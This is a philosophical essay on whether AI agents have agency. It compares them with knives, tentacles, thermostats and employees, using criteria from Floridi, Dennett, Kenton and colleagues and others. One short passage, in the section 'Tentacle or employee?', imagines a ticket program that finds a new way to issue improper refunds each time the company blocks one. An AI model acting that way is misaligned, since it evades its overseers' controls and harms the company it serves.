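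This holds even if the larger body is an agent in its own right. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in their book *Group Agency* (2011) that some organisations form beliefs and goals of their own and act on them, and that these need not match what most members think. Suppose three partners agree to open a second restaurant if there is enough demand and enough money. Anna thinks there is enough of both, Ben thinks there is only enough demand, and Carla thinks there is only enough money. If they vote on each condition separately, both pass by two votes to one and the firm opens the restaurant, although Ben and Carla think it should not. The decision belongs to the firm in a way that it does not belong to Ben or Carla, but it came about because each partner formed a judgment and voted on it.

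Being part of a larger agent therefore doesn't remove anyone's agency, though it may change which actions belong to which agent. For example, the restaurant served eighty dinners, and the fish cook cooked the fish. Similarly, clearing the backlog may be something the company did, but that leaves open whether the program did anything when it looked up an account and compared a purchase date with the refund policy.

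The counterexample of employees does not show that the program is an agent. Employees are already agents when they join a company, but other parts of agents, such as a kidney or a hand, are not agents themselves. Being part of an agent therefore doesn't rule out being one, but AI systems might still be parts that are not agents.

### The octopus's tentacle

Figà-Talamanca defends this position in *From AI to Octopi and Back*. The octopus is a good example because its tentacles are much more independent than a hand. They contain about three-fifths of its nervous system, and a severed tentacle keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. When an octopus fetches food, the tentacle has to bend in the right places to bring the item to the mouth, which is hard for a limb without bones. The nerves in the tentacle, not the brain, control where it bends.

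Figà-Talamanca argues that an octopus's tentacle satisfies a well-known set of criteria for artificial agents, since it is interactive, autonomous and adaptive. But few people would call it an agent. If a severed tentacle made exactly the movement of fetching, with the same nerve activity but no mouth to bring the food to, we could not say whether it was fetching the item, inspecting it or twitching. The movement counts as fetching only because of its role in the life of the octopus. Similarly, Figà-Talamanca argues, the software in a self-driving car computes routes and sends commands to the wheels, but this amounts to driving only because somebody wants to go somewhere.

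The tentacle lacks "functional unity", which means both generating goals and pursuing them. The octopus's brain is not an agent by this standard either, since it may generate goals but cannot carry them out alone, so only the whole octopus qualifies. Figà-Talamanca says that functional unity need not involve intentions or a will, so the account does not exclude machines by definition. He thinks existing AI systems lack it, but that a future general AI might have it, and that several AI systems working together might have it sooner. In that last case, only the combination would be an agent.

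Figà-Talamanca anticipates the objection about employees, using the example of a ship's crew. We understand what a sailor is doing only if we know that the crew is navigating a ship, so the sailor might seem to be a tentacle too. He answers that we can describe a sailor's steering or calculating as intentional even when we look at it in isolation, whereas we cannot do this for a compass. That is true, but a compass is an easier case than a tentacle because it is far simpler and does not adapt to anything. The comparison therefore does not help to answer the hard question of whether an AI agent's behaviour is intelligible in isolation.

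Someone who didn't know the company would probably follow the ticket program's overnight log quite well. A customer reports a broken kettle, the program finds the order, the refund tool returns an error, and the program tries a replacement instead. The reader would need to know what refunds are, as she would to follow a human clerk. But the log is easy to read partly because it contains the company's instructions.

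Whether an observer can interpret a movement also depends as much on the observer as on the thing that moves. Someone who has never seen a ship might not understand what a sailor is doing when he takes a sighting of the sun, but the sailor would still be acting. Figà-Talamanca's requirement that an agent generate its own goals is the more serious part of his case. But that requirement doesn't depend on the AI system's place in a larger whole, and it belongs with the inference from origin.

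His car example also assumes a driver. He writes that the person sitting in the car does the driving. This fits a commuter who supervises her own vehicle better than a passenger asleep in a driverless taxi. The sleeping passenger chose the destination, but passengers in ordinary taxis do that too, and we do not say they drive.

### Tentacle or employee?

One way to test whether an AI agent is more like an employee than a tentacle is to remove it from its surroundings. A severed tentacle keeps some reflexes for a few hours. An employee who resigns keeps her skills and plans, and soon uses them elsewhere. The ticket program falls between the two. Another company can install it and have it working the same day, but somebody has to give it new instructions first, because it does not start new work without them.

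One could also block the program's usual way of getting a result. A tentacle adjusts where it bends, but an employee whose payment software fails may ring the bank, offer store credit or leave a note for the morning shift. If the program switches to a different kind of method that would achieve the same result, that is evidence of functional agency, while repeating the failed request until the loop stops it is evidence against it.

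Conflict with the larger system would also help show whether a program has agency of its own. Employees sometimes work against their company, for instance by arranging refunds for friends. Unwanted behaviour alone is not enough, since a leaking pipe also does things that nobody wants. It would be stronger evidence if, each time the company blocked one way of issuing improper refunds, the program found another that benefited the same customers. A leaking pipe does not search for a new outlet after a repair, though water pressure may open one.

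These comparisons mix together parts of agency that can be separated: goals, awareness of the situation, planning and the means to act. Different people or things may supply each part. When a family hires a removal firm, the family supplies the goal and the firm supplies the route and the van. In the kitchen and server room examples, the parts are divided as follows.

| | Cook with knife and pan | Scheduled backup | AI agent at the ticket desk |
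|---|---|---|---|
| **Goals** | The cook | The administrator | The company and the administrator, with requests from customers |
| **Awareness of the situation** | The cook | The administrator, when she sets the schedule | The company's instructions for the background, the program for each customer's case |
| **Planning** | The cook | The administrator and the backup software's programmers, in advance | The program, ticket by ticket, within limits the company sets |
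| **Means to act** | The cook's hands, the knife and the pan | The backup program and the server | The tools that the company has connected |

The knife and the backup program appear only in the bottom row. The AI agent also supplies much of the planning and some of the awareness, which is why people buy it. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, explains that people often cannot specify every step of a task in advance, so they give the system an end goal and some constraints and leave it to work out the means. A driverless taxi would be useless if the passenger had to list each turn and each use of the brakes.

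The split also helps identify the candidate for agency. A language model with no tools can plan how to handle a refund, as an outside consultant might, but it cannot carry out the plan. So if anything at the ticket desk below the level of the company has functional agency, it is the running program, not the model alone. Like the fish cook, the program would then be both a whole with parts and a part of something larger.

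In the planning row, the ticket program resembles an employee working to a brief. In the goals row it looks more like a tentacle, since the company wanted the backlog cleared and nobody intended the program to have goals of its own. But the table records only what each party was *meant* to supply. A human adviser who plans for a client may let her own interests shape the advice, and developers may find it hard to train a system to plan well without also giving it tendencies that work like goals. Finding out whether that has happened in a particular program requires studying the program itself, not just its place in the company.

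## What separates a knife from an AI agent?

A knife has no agency, and if AI systems were like knives in every respect that matters to agency, they would have none either. Among defenders of this inference, Johnson compared AI systems to a landmine, Johnson and Verdicchio to a Roomba, and Ronacher to a compiler, a car and a drill. An AI agent resembles all of these in that people made it and use it for their own ends. Whether it also resembles them in the ways that matter depends on what agency requires. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several fairly exact criteria for agency, and we can check both a knife and an AI agent against them.

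### Tools, appliances and users of tools

The inference starts from the claim that an AI system is a tool, which Dron doubts in *Just a metatool?*. Dron, who researches learning and technology, defines a tool as an object that somebody uses to perform organised actions, for a purpose, on something other than the object itself. A dish sponge is a tool because a person does the washing with it. A dishwasher is an appliance because the machine controls the washing once somebody has loaded it. A sheepdog is not a tool either, although the shepherd's commands are.

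Dron puts generative AI closer to the sheepdog. The user's prompts are tools, but the system does the work itself, using other tools such as web crawlers and programming languages. Dron calls such a system a "metatool".

If this is right, the premise that an AI system is a tool like a knife is false, but a defender can easily repair it. By the same definition a dishwasher is not a tool, and few people credit dishwashers with agency. In Dron's view, generative AI acts on its users' intentions and has less agency than words like "assistant" and "co-worker" suggest. So the defender can say that an AI agent is an elaborate appliance, and we then need to know what appliances lack that agency requires.

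### Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed a well-known set of criteria in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They are the ones that, according to Figà-Talamanca, an octopus's tentacle meets:

1. Interactivity: the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
2. Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus. (This is narrower than operational autonomy.)
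3. Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Floridi and Sanders apply these criteria at a "level of abstraction", which is the set of features an observer decides to look at. If we look only at a knife's position and sharpness, the knife is interactive in a weak sense, because it moves when someone moves it and gets blunter when someone uses it. But it does nothing unprompted and has no rules to change. A server with a scheduled backup, if we count its clock as part of it, starts copying files at two in the morning without a stimulus, but it follows the same rules every night.

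The ticket program seems to meet all three criteria. It responds to customers, moves from one step to the next without a new message from anyone, and may handle the rest of the ticket differently if one kind of reply fails. The company's staff would say that it had changed its approach. The developer might disagree, because the model's weights, the very large set of numbers produced by training, stay the same all night as they turn text into more text. Only the text that the loop feeds in changes.

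*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* similarly distinguishes the user's view of an artificial agent from the designer's. It argues that, from the designer's view, an agent that runs on an unmodifiable table of instructions differs from a human being. The paper's conclusion is about moral agency, but the distinction also explains why two well-informed people can disagree about whether the ticket program adapts.

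Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, objects instead to how Floridi and Sanders describe an agent before they introduce their criteria. They describe it as a system that produces an effect on its environment, and accept that an earthquake fits this description. Van Lier argues that "agent" then means little more than "cause" or "force", when an agent should be something that actions can be *up to*. The three criteria are stricter than that opening description, but they do not mention goals, so they leave out much of what we want to know about the ticket program.

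### Predicting behaviour from goals

Dennett described three stances we can take to predict what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we work from what it is made of. In the design stance, we assume it will do what somebody designed it to do, as we do when we set an alarm clock. In the intentional stance, we assume it has beliefs and goals and will act rationally on them. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) explains that we can judge this last assumption by its usefulness alone, whether or not the thing *really* has beliefs.

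Supposing that a knife wants to cut doesn't help anyone predict what it will do. This approach, Dennett's intentional stance, doesn't help with the backup either, because the administrator can read the script. A thermostat is a less clear case. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett uses Dennett's approach to explain why a thermostat closed its switch at noon: it perceived that the temperature was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be 65, and thought that closing the switch would get it there. This account fits, but we could do without it, since one simple mechanism explains everything the thermostat does.

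Bennett contrasts this with an animal that seeks food in many ways, depending on what it senses. A physiologist who traced the mechanism behind each movement would probably find nothing that united these movements and set them apart from the animal's other behaviour. They belong together because they lead to food. In such a case, the intentional stance gives us an understanding that a mechanical description does not.

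The ticket program is more like the animal. To settle one complaint, it may search the orders, write to the warehouse and issue a refund. These steps belong together because each helps to settle the complaint. As computer operations, they have no more in common with each other than with anything else the program does. The company also relies on the intentional stance. No one there can work out from the weights how the program will handle an unusual ticket, but they can make a good guess by assuming it will try to resolve the ticket within the refund policy.

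### Changing what an action does

One weakness of this approach is that a thing can behave as if it had a goal by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. We could describe the rock as trying to stop the water, and its behaviour would fit that description, but it would not do anything differently if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably charge a different amount if it found out that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

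Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents as systems that would change their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions had different effects. The example of Mr Jones and his sprinkler illustrates the same idea. To apply the definition, we have to change what an action does and see whether the system chooses differently, not only watch its ordinary behaviour.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. There is a piece of cheese, which is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, its chance of finding the cheese is

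0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If the mouse goes left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30, so it should go right. If the experimenter then swaps the probabilities, so that the cheese is usually on the left, the mouse's chances swap too, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left. The same happens if the experimenter leaves the cheese alone and changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips. A clockwork mouse that always turned right would do just as well at first, but it would not respond to either change.

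An experimenter can also test which of these things the mouse is after. If getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to adjust to the ice, because its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese. A company could run a similar test at the ticket desk. Suppose the program normally works to get customers back into their accounts, and the company then tells it that tickets will close after one reply whatever happens. If the program stops making that effort, it was pursuing closed tickets rather than satisfied customers.

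Here is what happens when we change the effect of an action for five things from the kitchen and the server room. The pan with a thermostat is an electric frying pan that switches its current on whenever the pan is below a set temperature.

| | Usual effect | Altered effect | What changes in response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Knife** | Pressing it down cuts the onion | The onion is frozen and the blade skids off | Nothing in the knife. The cook thaws the onion |
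| **Pan** | Its heat browns the onion | There is sugar in the pan, so the same heat burns the onion | Nothing in the pan. The cook turns down the gas |
| **Pan with a thermostat** | The current warms the pan quickly | A worn heating element warms it half as fast | The heating. The current stays on for longer |
| **Server with a fixed backup script** | Copying the files produces a usable backup | Another program now wipes the backup disk every morning | Nothing in the script. It copies the files again the next night |
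| **AI agent clearing tickets** | An email with a reset link lets the customer back in | Spam filters begin to catch the emails | The plan. The program sends a code by text message |

The thermostat adapts in the sense that it makes up for the worn element, but its rule has not changed. It still switches the current on below the set temperature, and the pan takes longer to get there. It would follow the same rule even if someone rewired the pan so that the current cooled it. It would detect a cold pan, switch the current on, make the pan colder still, and never stop.

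The last row describes what a competent program would do if it could send text messages and customers replied that no email had come. A poor program might keep sending the same link, so we would have to test a given program to find out what it does.

The backup script responds only to problems its programmer foresaw, whereas the ticket program can start sending texts without anyone having written a rule about spam filters. A defender could rightly object that the programmer could have added a line telling the script to check the disk each morning and use another one if the files were missing, and that a long enough script could match the ticket program on any list of problems drawn up in advance. The fairest test would therefore use changes that neither the developer nor the company had anticipated.

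This test works only if the system has some way to learn of the change, since a person who knew nothing about the spam filters would also go on sending emails. Kenton and colleagues' proof that their procedure identifies agents correctly also assumes, among other things, that agents always choose the best available action, which no clerk or language model does. A program that fails to adapt may therefore still have a goal and just be bad at pursuing it.

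### Counting the designer in

The thermostat fails the test only if we consider it by itself. Kenton and colleagues point out that if its designers had known the heater would cool the room, they would have built a different thermostat. So the combination of the thermostat and the process that created it does change when the thermostat's effects change, and they count that combination as an agent. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

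This amounts to a formal version of the socio-technical argument. There is no agent if we draw the boundary around the artefact alone, but there is one if we include the people who made it. The same is true of the knife, since a cutler who learned that onions had become as hard as wood would make a saw. In these cases the argument's defenders are right that people do the adapting.

Kenton and colleagues extend the point to much of AI. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by rewarding it for good results, then usually freeze its policy. The frozen policy would pursue something different only if someone retrained it in a different environment. Kenton and colleagues conclude that for most such systems, the agent is the training process and not the finished policy. The ticket program's weights are also frozen, so one might expect the same conclusion about it.

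But the program can change its plan without anyone changing its weights. Kenton and colleagues remark that people are easy to classify as agents partly because you can simply tell them that an action now has a different effect. You can also tell a language model, as the customers did in the spam-filter case. Everything that explains the switch to text messages happened during the night, while the administrator was asleep and the developer was not involved. Training gave the program the ability to respond to what it was told, but the cook's upbringing also gave her many of her abilities, and we call her an agent without counting her parents as part of the system.

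Another example from Kenton and colleagues is more favourable to the defenders. A person and a robot work towards the same goal, but only the person knows exactly what she wants, and the robot has to infer it from what she does. The procedure assigns all the decisions to a single agent. It would also merge the ticket program and the company if their goals were identical, as someone who believes that only the whole acts would expect. However, Kenton and colleagues regard the merging of the person and the robot as an error. It happens because the example breaks one of the assumptions behind their proof, and they hope that later work will separate the two agents. The procedure would also merge two human colleagues who shared a goal.

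### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every verdict about agency depends on where observers draw such lines. They begin with four conditions for agency, which they take mainly from Barandiaran and colleagues. The system must be distinct from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to that goal. Each condition requires the observer to make a decision first, and the four decisions together make up a "frame":

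1. Where the system ends. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person wielding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick may be part of the one who acts or part of the surroundings.
2. Which causes to include. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, we could describe falling over as something the wall does. If we include the ball and its operator, the wall no longer looks like the source of the action.
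3. What counts as a meaningful goal. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees behaves exactly as if that were its goal, and a rock behaves as if it wanted to roll downhill.
4. Which changes count as adapting. A rule may produce different actions in different situations, and yet the rule itself may stay the same.

Abel and colleagues call these choices "arbitrary". This might suggest that anyone can make anything an agent just by calling it one, and so the disagreement about AI is only about words.

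A question can have a correct answer within each frame of reference even when the answer differs between frames. A passenger walking along a moving train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track. An inspector who wants to catch up with her needs her speed relative to the carriage. Similarly, suppose the company decides to study the running program by itself, for one night, and to count a switch from emails to text messages as a change of plan. The program's behavior then determines the answer.

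Some frames are also better than others. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose one, but suggest that Dennett's idea of usefulness could become a principle for choosing. Kenton and colleagues accept that their own test depends on which variables the observer includes, and they add some practical rules, such as that it must be clear how to measure and change each variable. Abel and colleagues jokingly attribute to a rock the goal of "convincing all observers that it is a rock", which would be hard to measure or change.

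Abel and colleagues cite an earlier proof that any policy can be classed as adaptive or not, depending on which changes one counts. A defender could choose to count only changes in the model's weights, and the ticket program would then adapt no more than the knife. But the cook can also be described as following a single fixed rule that leads from everything she has ever experienced to what she does next, and on that description she never adapts either. To say that the cook is an agent and the program is not, the defender has to explain why a change in a brain counts as adaptation and a change in the text that a model works from does not.

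A cook remembers what she learned last week, while an AI agent starts each session afresh unless somebody has arranged for it to save notes. This difference makes the agent less like the cook, but it does not make it any more like a knife.

### Degrees of agency

Several writers think agency comes in degrees. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) turns the test from *Discovering Agents* into a definition of functional agency with three conditions. The system must generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes so that it does at least as well as before. Each condition has levels. At the lowest level of the first condition, for instance, a system only reacts to what it senses at the moment, while a human acts on flexible knowledge and beliefs.

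On this definition a thermostat has no functional agency, because its design assumes a fixed relationship between heating and temperature and it can't adjust if that changes. A self-driving car has a good deal of functional agency. Miehling and colleagues say that language models adapt to the context of a conversation but represent only correlations between prompts and responses, whereas the car has a model of what steering and braking will do. That judgement is about language models in 2025, considered by themselves. An AI agent also sees the results of its own actions, so it has more to go on than correlations in old text. But it can see what happened after it sent a refund without understanding why. The three conditions treat adaptation and understanding separately, because a system could adapt by trial and error with very little idea of what it was doing.

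Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, avoid a definition and list four features that make a system more agentic, especially when they occur together:

1. Underspecification: people give it a goal without saying how to reach it.
2. Directness of impact: its actions affect the world without a person in between.
3. Goal-directedness: it behaves as if it had a measurable objective.
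4. Long-term planning: its decisions depend on one another over time.

They use the example of a literature review. A researcher using a search engine has to type each query, choose what to read and write the text. A more agentic system would need only the topic. It would choose the papers itself, and the researcher would have no control over that choice.

Chan and colleagues also distinguish agency from autonomy. Many factory robots work for long periods with no human operator, but they stay in the factory and affect only what they are meant to make, so on this account they are autonomous but have no agency. The backup script is similar. The ticket program also runs by itself, but somebody has left it to decide how to deal with each customer. So if a defender shows that AI agents run unattended, as factory robots do, that doesn't show that the two are alike in other respects.

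Chan and colleagues reply to Johnson and Verdicchio, whom they quote as saying that designers control the behaviour of computational artefacts. They think this overlooks how systems that learn can respond and interact in ways their developers did not foresee. They agree with the AI Myths website that talk of AI agency can hide human labour and decisions, and they hold people responsible. Yet they draw the opposite conclusion about agency, because people who think AI systems cannot have it will not notice when they are handing over their own. This is a reason to investigate whether AI systems have agency, not evidence that any do, but their four features are a guide to what to look for.

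In *Agency in Humans and AI*, the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton list seven capacities, which a system may have to different degrees:

1. representing its surroundings, its own state and its options
2. having goals or values
3. working out what each option is worth
4. choosing on that basis
5. planning and monitoring a sequence of actions
6. learning from results that differ from what it expected
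7. doing all this more or less independently

A motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any of these capacities, since it can only start a fixed response. A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds somewhere to settle. A robot vacuum that learns the layout of a room and checks how dusty the floor is also has several of the capacities. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva and the vacuum are agents of a limited kind. They contrast them with a grain of sand in a current or a speck of dust in a draught, which may follow the same path.

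So they count a Roomba-like machine as an agent. Johnson and Verdicchio wrote only about the limits that people set for the Roomba, so the two views need not conflict.

Chai and Railton also say that people still set most of the end goals of AI systems, and Miehling and colleagues describe functional agency as autonomy in means but not in ends. Someone who thinks an agent needs ends of its own will not accept autonomy in means as enough, but that objection is about where the ends come from, which is a separate question from how an AI agent differs from a knife.

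### Neither tool nor full agent

If agency has several dimensions, a system can score high on some and very low on others. Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, calls this pattern of scores an "agential profile" and argues that AI systems have an unusual one. Crook's example is a video recommendation system trained to keep people watching. It scores high on goal-directedness and on how closely its parts work together, and fairly high on learning and flexibility. It scores low on acting unprompted and on coordinating its actions over time, and lowest on reflecting about its goals and on having a body. A bacterium, a human and an industrial robot each have a different profile. Crook describes the scores as rough estimates, so they only illustrate the idea.

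Crook argues that people recognise agents largely by superficial signs, such as a body that moves by itself, which helps to explain why the comparison with knives comes so naturally. If you meet a growling dog while out running, you see at once that it might interfere with your plans, and you slow down or go another way. A recommender system has no body, but it learns, adjusts to its user and pursues its objective, and these are among the things that make an agent hard to deal with. According to Crook, people may spend longer on a video site than they want to partly because they do not realise that they are dealing with something agent-like and so do not take care.

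There is little evidence for this last step. Studies link recommender systems to excessive viewing, but Crook acknowledges that the role played by people's failure to recognise agency is the most contentious part of the account and needs more research. The profile also fits a recommender system better than an AI agent, which carries out long sequences of coordinated steps. Still, if Crook is right about how people recognise agents, we can learn little about what is running on a server rack from the fact that it seems more like a kitchen appliance than a dog.

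### What about intention?

Someone who accepts all of this may still object that these criteria concern the wrong thing, because they cover only what a system does or would do if circumstances changed. Johnson held that an agent must have an intending to act, and a program could switch from emails to text messages without intending anything. Kenton and colleagues themselves put "knew" and "expects it" in quotation marks when they describe how agents respond to a change.

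Van Lier gives the example of a "self-driving laboratory", in which an AI system and a robotic platform can generate hypotheses and design and run experiments to test them. The laboratory seems autonomous compared with older equipment, but compared with a scientist it may seem only to have automated a larger share of a routine, within limits imposed by its training and equipment. Van Lier does not choose between these descriptions, but thinks we need a stricter idea of agency to ask which is right.

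A functionalist would reply that there is no separate thing for the criteria to miss. Functionalism is the view that the job a mental state does makes it the kind of state it is. An intention, on this view, is a state that results from what someone believes and wants, settles what she will do, and guides her until she has done it or has a reason to give up. If some state of the ticket program does that job, it is an intention, whatever the program runs on. Dennett sets aside whether a computer really has intentions, but a functionalist thinks the question has an answer that we can look for.

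The functionalist reply has its own difficulty. A program that contained a gigantic table with a suitable response for every possible sequence of messages would pass any test of behaviour, including the one with the spam filters. But it is hard to believe that looking up a table entry involves an intention. A functionalist can answer that the program has no state that functions as an intention, because its table contains only a separate entry for each situation. That seems right, but it means that tests of behaviour can establish only functional agency. Establishing intentional agency also requires examining how the system produces its behaviour.

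Comparing an AI agent with a knife can't settle whether the agent has intentional agency. A knife lacks functional agency because it does not adjust what it does when its effects change, and it lacks intentional agency because it has no internal states that could be intentions. An AI agent can have functional agency. Whether it also has intentional agency depends on what intentions are and on what happens inside the model, so anyone who argues that it lacks intentional agency needs evidence about language models.

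## Does being built and instructed by people rule out goals of one's own?

The argument that a machine built and instructed by people cannot have goals of its own is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had no pretensions "to originate anything" and could do only what we know how to order it to do.

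Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, treated Lovelace's remark as an objection to the idea that machines could think. One of his replies was that the evidence she had about the Analytical Engine did not show that no machine could ever originate anything. Another was that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He expected critics to answer that the surprise came from his own mind and was no credit to the machine. They would have a point, since the weather also surprises us and we don't call it original. His best reply was that nobody can be certain that her own original work is not just the growth of a seed planted by her teachers.

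Turing also suggested building a machine like a child's mind and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He compared the machine's initial structure to hereditary material and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected that the machine's teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it.

This describes a language model better than Lovelace's remark does. No one at the company that supplies the ticket desk's software knows how to write out the orders for handling an unusual complaint. But a defender of the inference can argue from goals instead of orders, because people decided that the program should settle complaints even if they don't know how it does so.

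### Whose goal is it?

Popa (2021) defends this version in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Popa's main example is software that monitors a patient's mental health. It can recognise warning signs that nobody listed for it and suggest a helpline, unlike a chatbot with a fixed list of replies. It may even set its own sub-goals. But its designers decided that it should encourage people to seek help, and Popa argues that the top-level goals of AI systems always come from people in this way.

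Popa argues that an AI system that learns and acts according to a goal has "minimal agency", unlike a hammer, but that the goal belongs to the people who researched, designed and approved the system. In Popa's view, only more advanced agents, such as adult humans, pursue goals of their own. Noller (2024), in *Extended human agency*, similarly treats AI as an extension of human agency.

Popa wants to keep people responsible, and the account does this well. Suppose a robot toy learns to race around a flat and injures a child. Popa says it acted in line with its intended goal, to entertain, but broke a safety norm that its designers should have considered. We learn from this what the designers did wrong, but we learn less about the robot, because the designers would have had the same intention whatever the robot had learned to aim at.

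Popa attributes the goals of survival and reproduction even to animals that cannot represent such goals, which raises a further difficulty. A goldfish did not choose these goals, so an animal can have a goal without having chosen it. The remaining difference is that someone designed the AI system for a purpose, while nobody literally designed the goldfish. We then need a reason to think that being designed for a purpose prevents something from having purposes of its own.

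### Original and derived intentionality

Philosophers have looked for that reason mostly in theories of meaning. They use "intentionality" for the property of being *about* something, as a map is about a town and a belief that it is raining is about the weather. Intending to do something is only one example. A shopping list has derived intentionality, because its marks are about onions only because people use them that way. A state has original intentionality if it doesn't get its intentionality from anyone else. Many philosophers think human thoughts have original intentionality and artefacts do not.

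Dennett illustrated derived intentionality with an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. Suppose somebody ships it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa coin has the same weight, size and metal. A quarter-balboa puts the machine into the same internal state as a quarter did. But if the new owner chose the machine to detect quarter-balboas, that state now means "quarter-balboa", and accepting an American quarter has become a mistake. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so what it detects depends entirely on what people want it for.

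If all artefacts are like this, the ticket program's "goal" of settling a complaint is only the company's goal, just as the drinks machine's "mistake" is a mistake only from its owner's point of view. Dennett thought this conclusion was much harder to accept for a more capable machine, and designed a thought experiment to show this.

### The survival machine

Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to get there is to lie unconscious in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for about four hundred years, and you can't count on your descendants to look after it. You could install it somewhere with plenty of sunlight and water, but then it couldn't move if someone decided to build a motorway there. So you build a giant robot to carry the capsule around.

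You will be asleep and unable to steer the robot, so it has to find energy, notice dangers and make its own plans as circumstances change. Other people may have had the same idea, so it also has to be able to compete with other robots for supplies and work out when an alliance would be worthwhile. You therefore build it to derive new goals from its situation and its main goal of keeping you alive.

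Some of these secondary goals may lead to projects that last a century, and some may be bad for you despite your best efforts as a designer. Another robot might persuade yours to abandon its mission for another.

Someone who denies that artefacts can have original intentionality has to say that this robot only behaves as if it decides and plans, because all its purposes come from yours. Dennett then points out that the biologist Richard Dawkins describes living things, including us, as survival machines for their genes. Genes cannot respond to events quickly or with any understanding, but over a very long time natural selection has produced bodies and brains that preserve them. Like the robot, we can have interests that conflict with our original purpose, for example when we decide not to have children.

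If the robot's purposes are merely borrowed because of where they came from, so are ours. Dennett accepted that our intentionality is derived but held that it is still real. So if it is absurd to say that people only behave as if they had plans, the robot's origin is not a reason to deny that it has plans.

### Does natural selection lend us purposes?

Dennett (1994), in *Postscript, 1994*, recalled being astonished that philosophers dismissed this idea, since he thought the biology behind it was uncontroversial. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, argues that the biology is controversial. Dennett's comparison requires natural selection to help explain our minds the way a programmer's design explains a program, and philosophers of biology dispute whether selection can do this.

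Elliott Sober, for instance, argues that selection only eliminates organisms. Suppose an animal has two offspring, and only one has a useful new trait. The one without it dies, and the other passes the trait to a daughter. Mutation and inheritance explain why the daughter has the trait, and the death of her parent's sibling made no difference to that. Karen Neander replies that selection does help to explain such traits when its effects accumulate over many generations.

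If Sober is right, an AI system's origin may explain its goals more directly than our origin explains ours, because developers usually train a network by adjusting its weights little by little instead of making many networks and discarding the failures. But explaining where a goal came from does not show that it belongs to someone else. For example, a woman's upbringing may completely explain why she hates waste, but she is still the one who hates it.

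The philosopher John Searle, one of the main defenders of original intentionality, rejected the comparison for another reason. In a passage from *The Rediscovery of the Mind* quoted in the blog post *From John Searle's Rediscovery of the Mind on physicalist reductions of intentionality* (2006), he says that Darwin's major contribution was to remove purpose from evolution. On that view, natural selection has no purposes, so ours cannot derive from them. Dennett (1993) says in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind* that Searle even denied that the heart has any function apart from the importance we attach to some of its effects. Dennett objected that, on this view, an aeroplane's wings would really be for flying but an eagle's would not.

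Searle is right that evolution wants nothing, and Dennett himself says that it has no foresight and represents nothing. But Searle's answer does not show that a system built by people can't have goals of its own, because he thinks real intentionality depends on consciousness. He held that an unconscious state can be about something only if it could, in principle, become conscious. In his chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2014), he says that consciousness creates things that exist only relative to observers, but does not itself exist only relative to observers. If consciousness is what matters, it makes no difference who built the system that has it.

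One of Searle's own thought experiments shows that being built by people does not rule out having goals of one's own. Doctors gradually replace a patient's failing brain with silicon chips. Searle thinks the idea that her thoughts and experiences would continue is empirically absurd, but he accepts that it is logically possible. If they did continue, she would have a manufactured brain and goals of her own. Anyone who follows Searle in denying that AI systems have agency of their own must therefore show that these systems are not conscious, and cannot do so just by pointing out that people made them.

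### A person made to order

We can set aside the dispute about natural selection by imagining a person who has a real designer. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines such a person in his zygote argument, in *Free Will and Luck* (2006). The story is set in a deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens.

A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the world, so she can work out which fertilised egg, or zygote, would grow into a man who would bring about the event. She creates that zygote in a woman called Mary. The child, Ernie, grows up to be a thoughtful adult with good self-control. Thirty years later he considers his reasons, judges that a certain action is best and does it, as Diana planned.

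The argument then goes like this:

1. Because of how Diana made him, Ernie does not act freely and is not morally responsible for what he does.
2. In a deterministic world, there is no relevant difference between Ernie's origin and that of anyone else.
3. So nobody in a deterministic world acts freely or is morally responsible.

Compatibilists, who believe that freedom is compatible with determinism, have to reject one of the first two steps. Many reject the first, saying that Ernie has the same capacities as any other sensible adult and so is equally responsible, however odd his conception was. Others reject the second, saying that it matters that Diana intended the result. Mele does not take a side on whether compatibilism is true.

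Both sides can agree that Ernie acted. Diana planned the event, but Ernie considered the reasons and performed the action that caused it. Even if we shouldn't blame him because of his origin, he still made a decision, rather than something merely happening in his body. So a designer's intentions might remove a person's responsibility without removing their agency.

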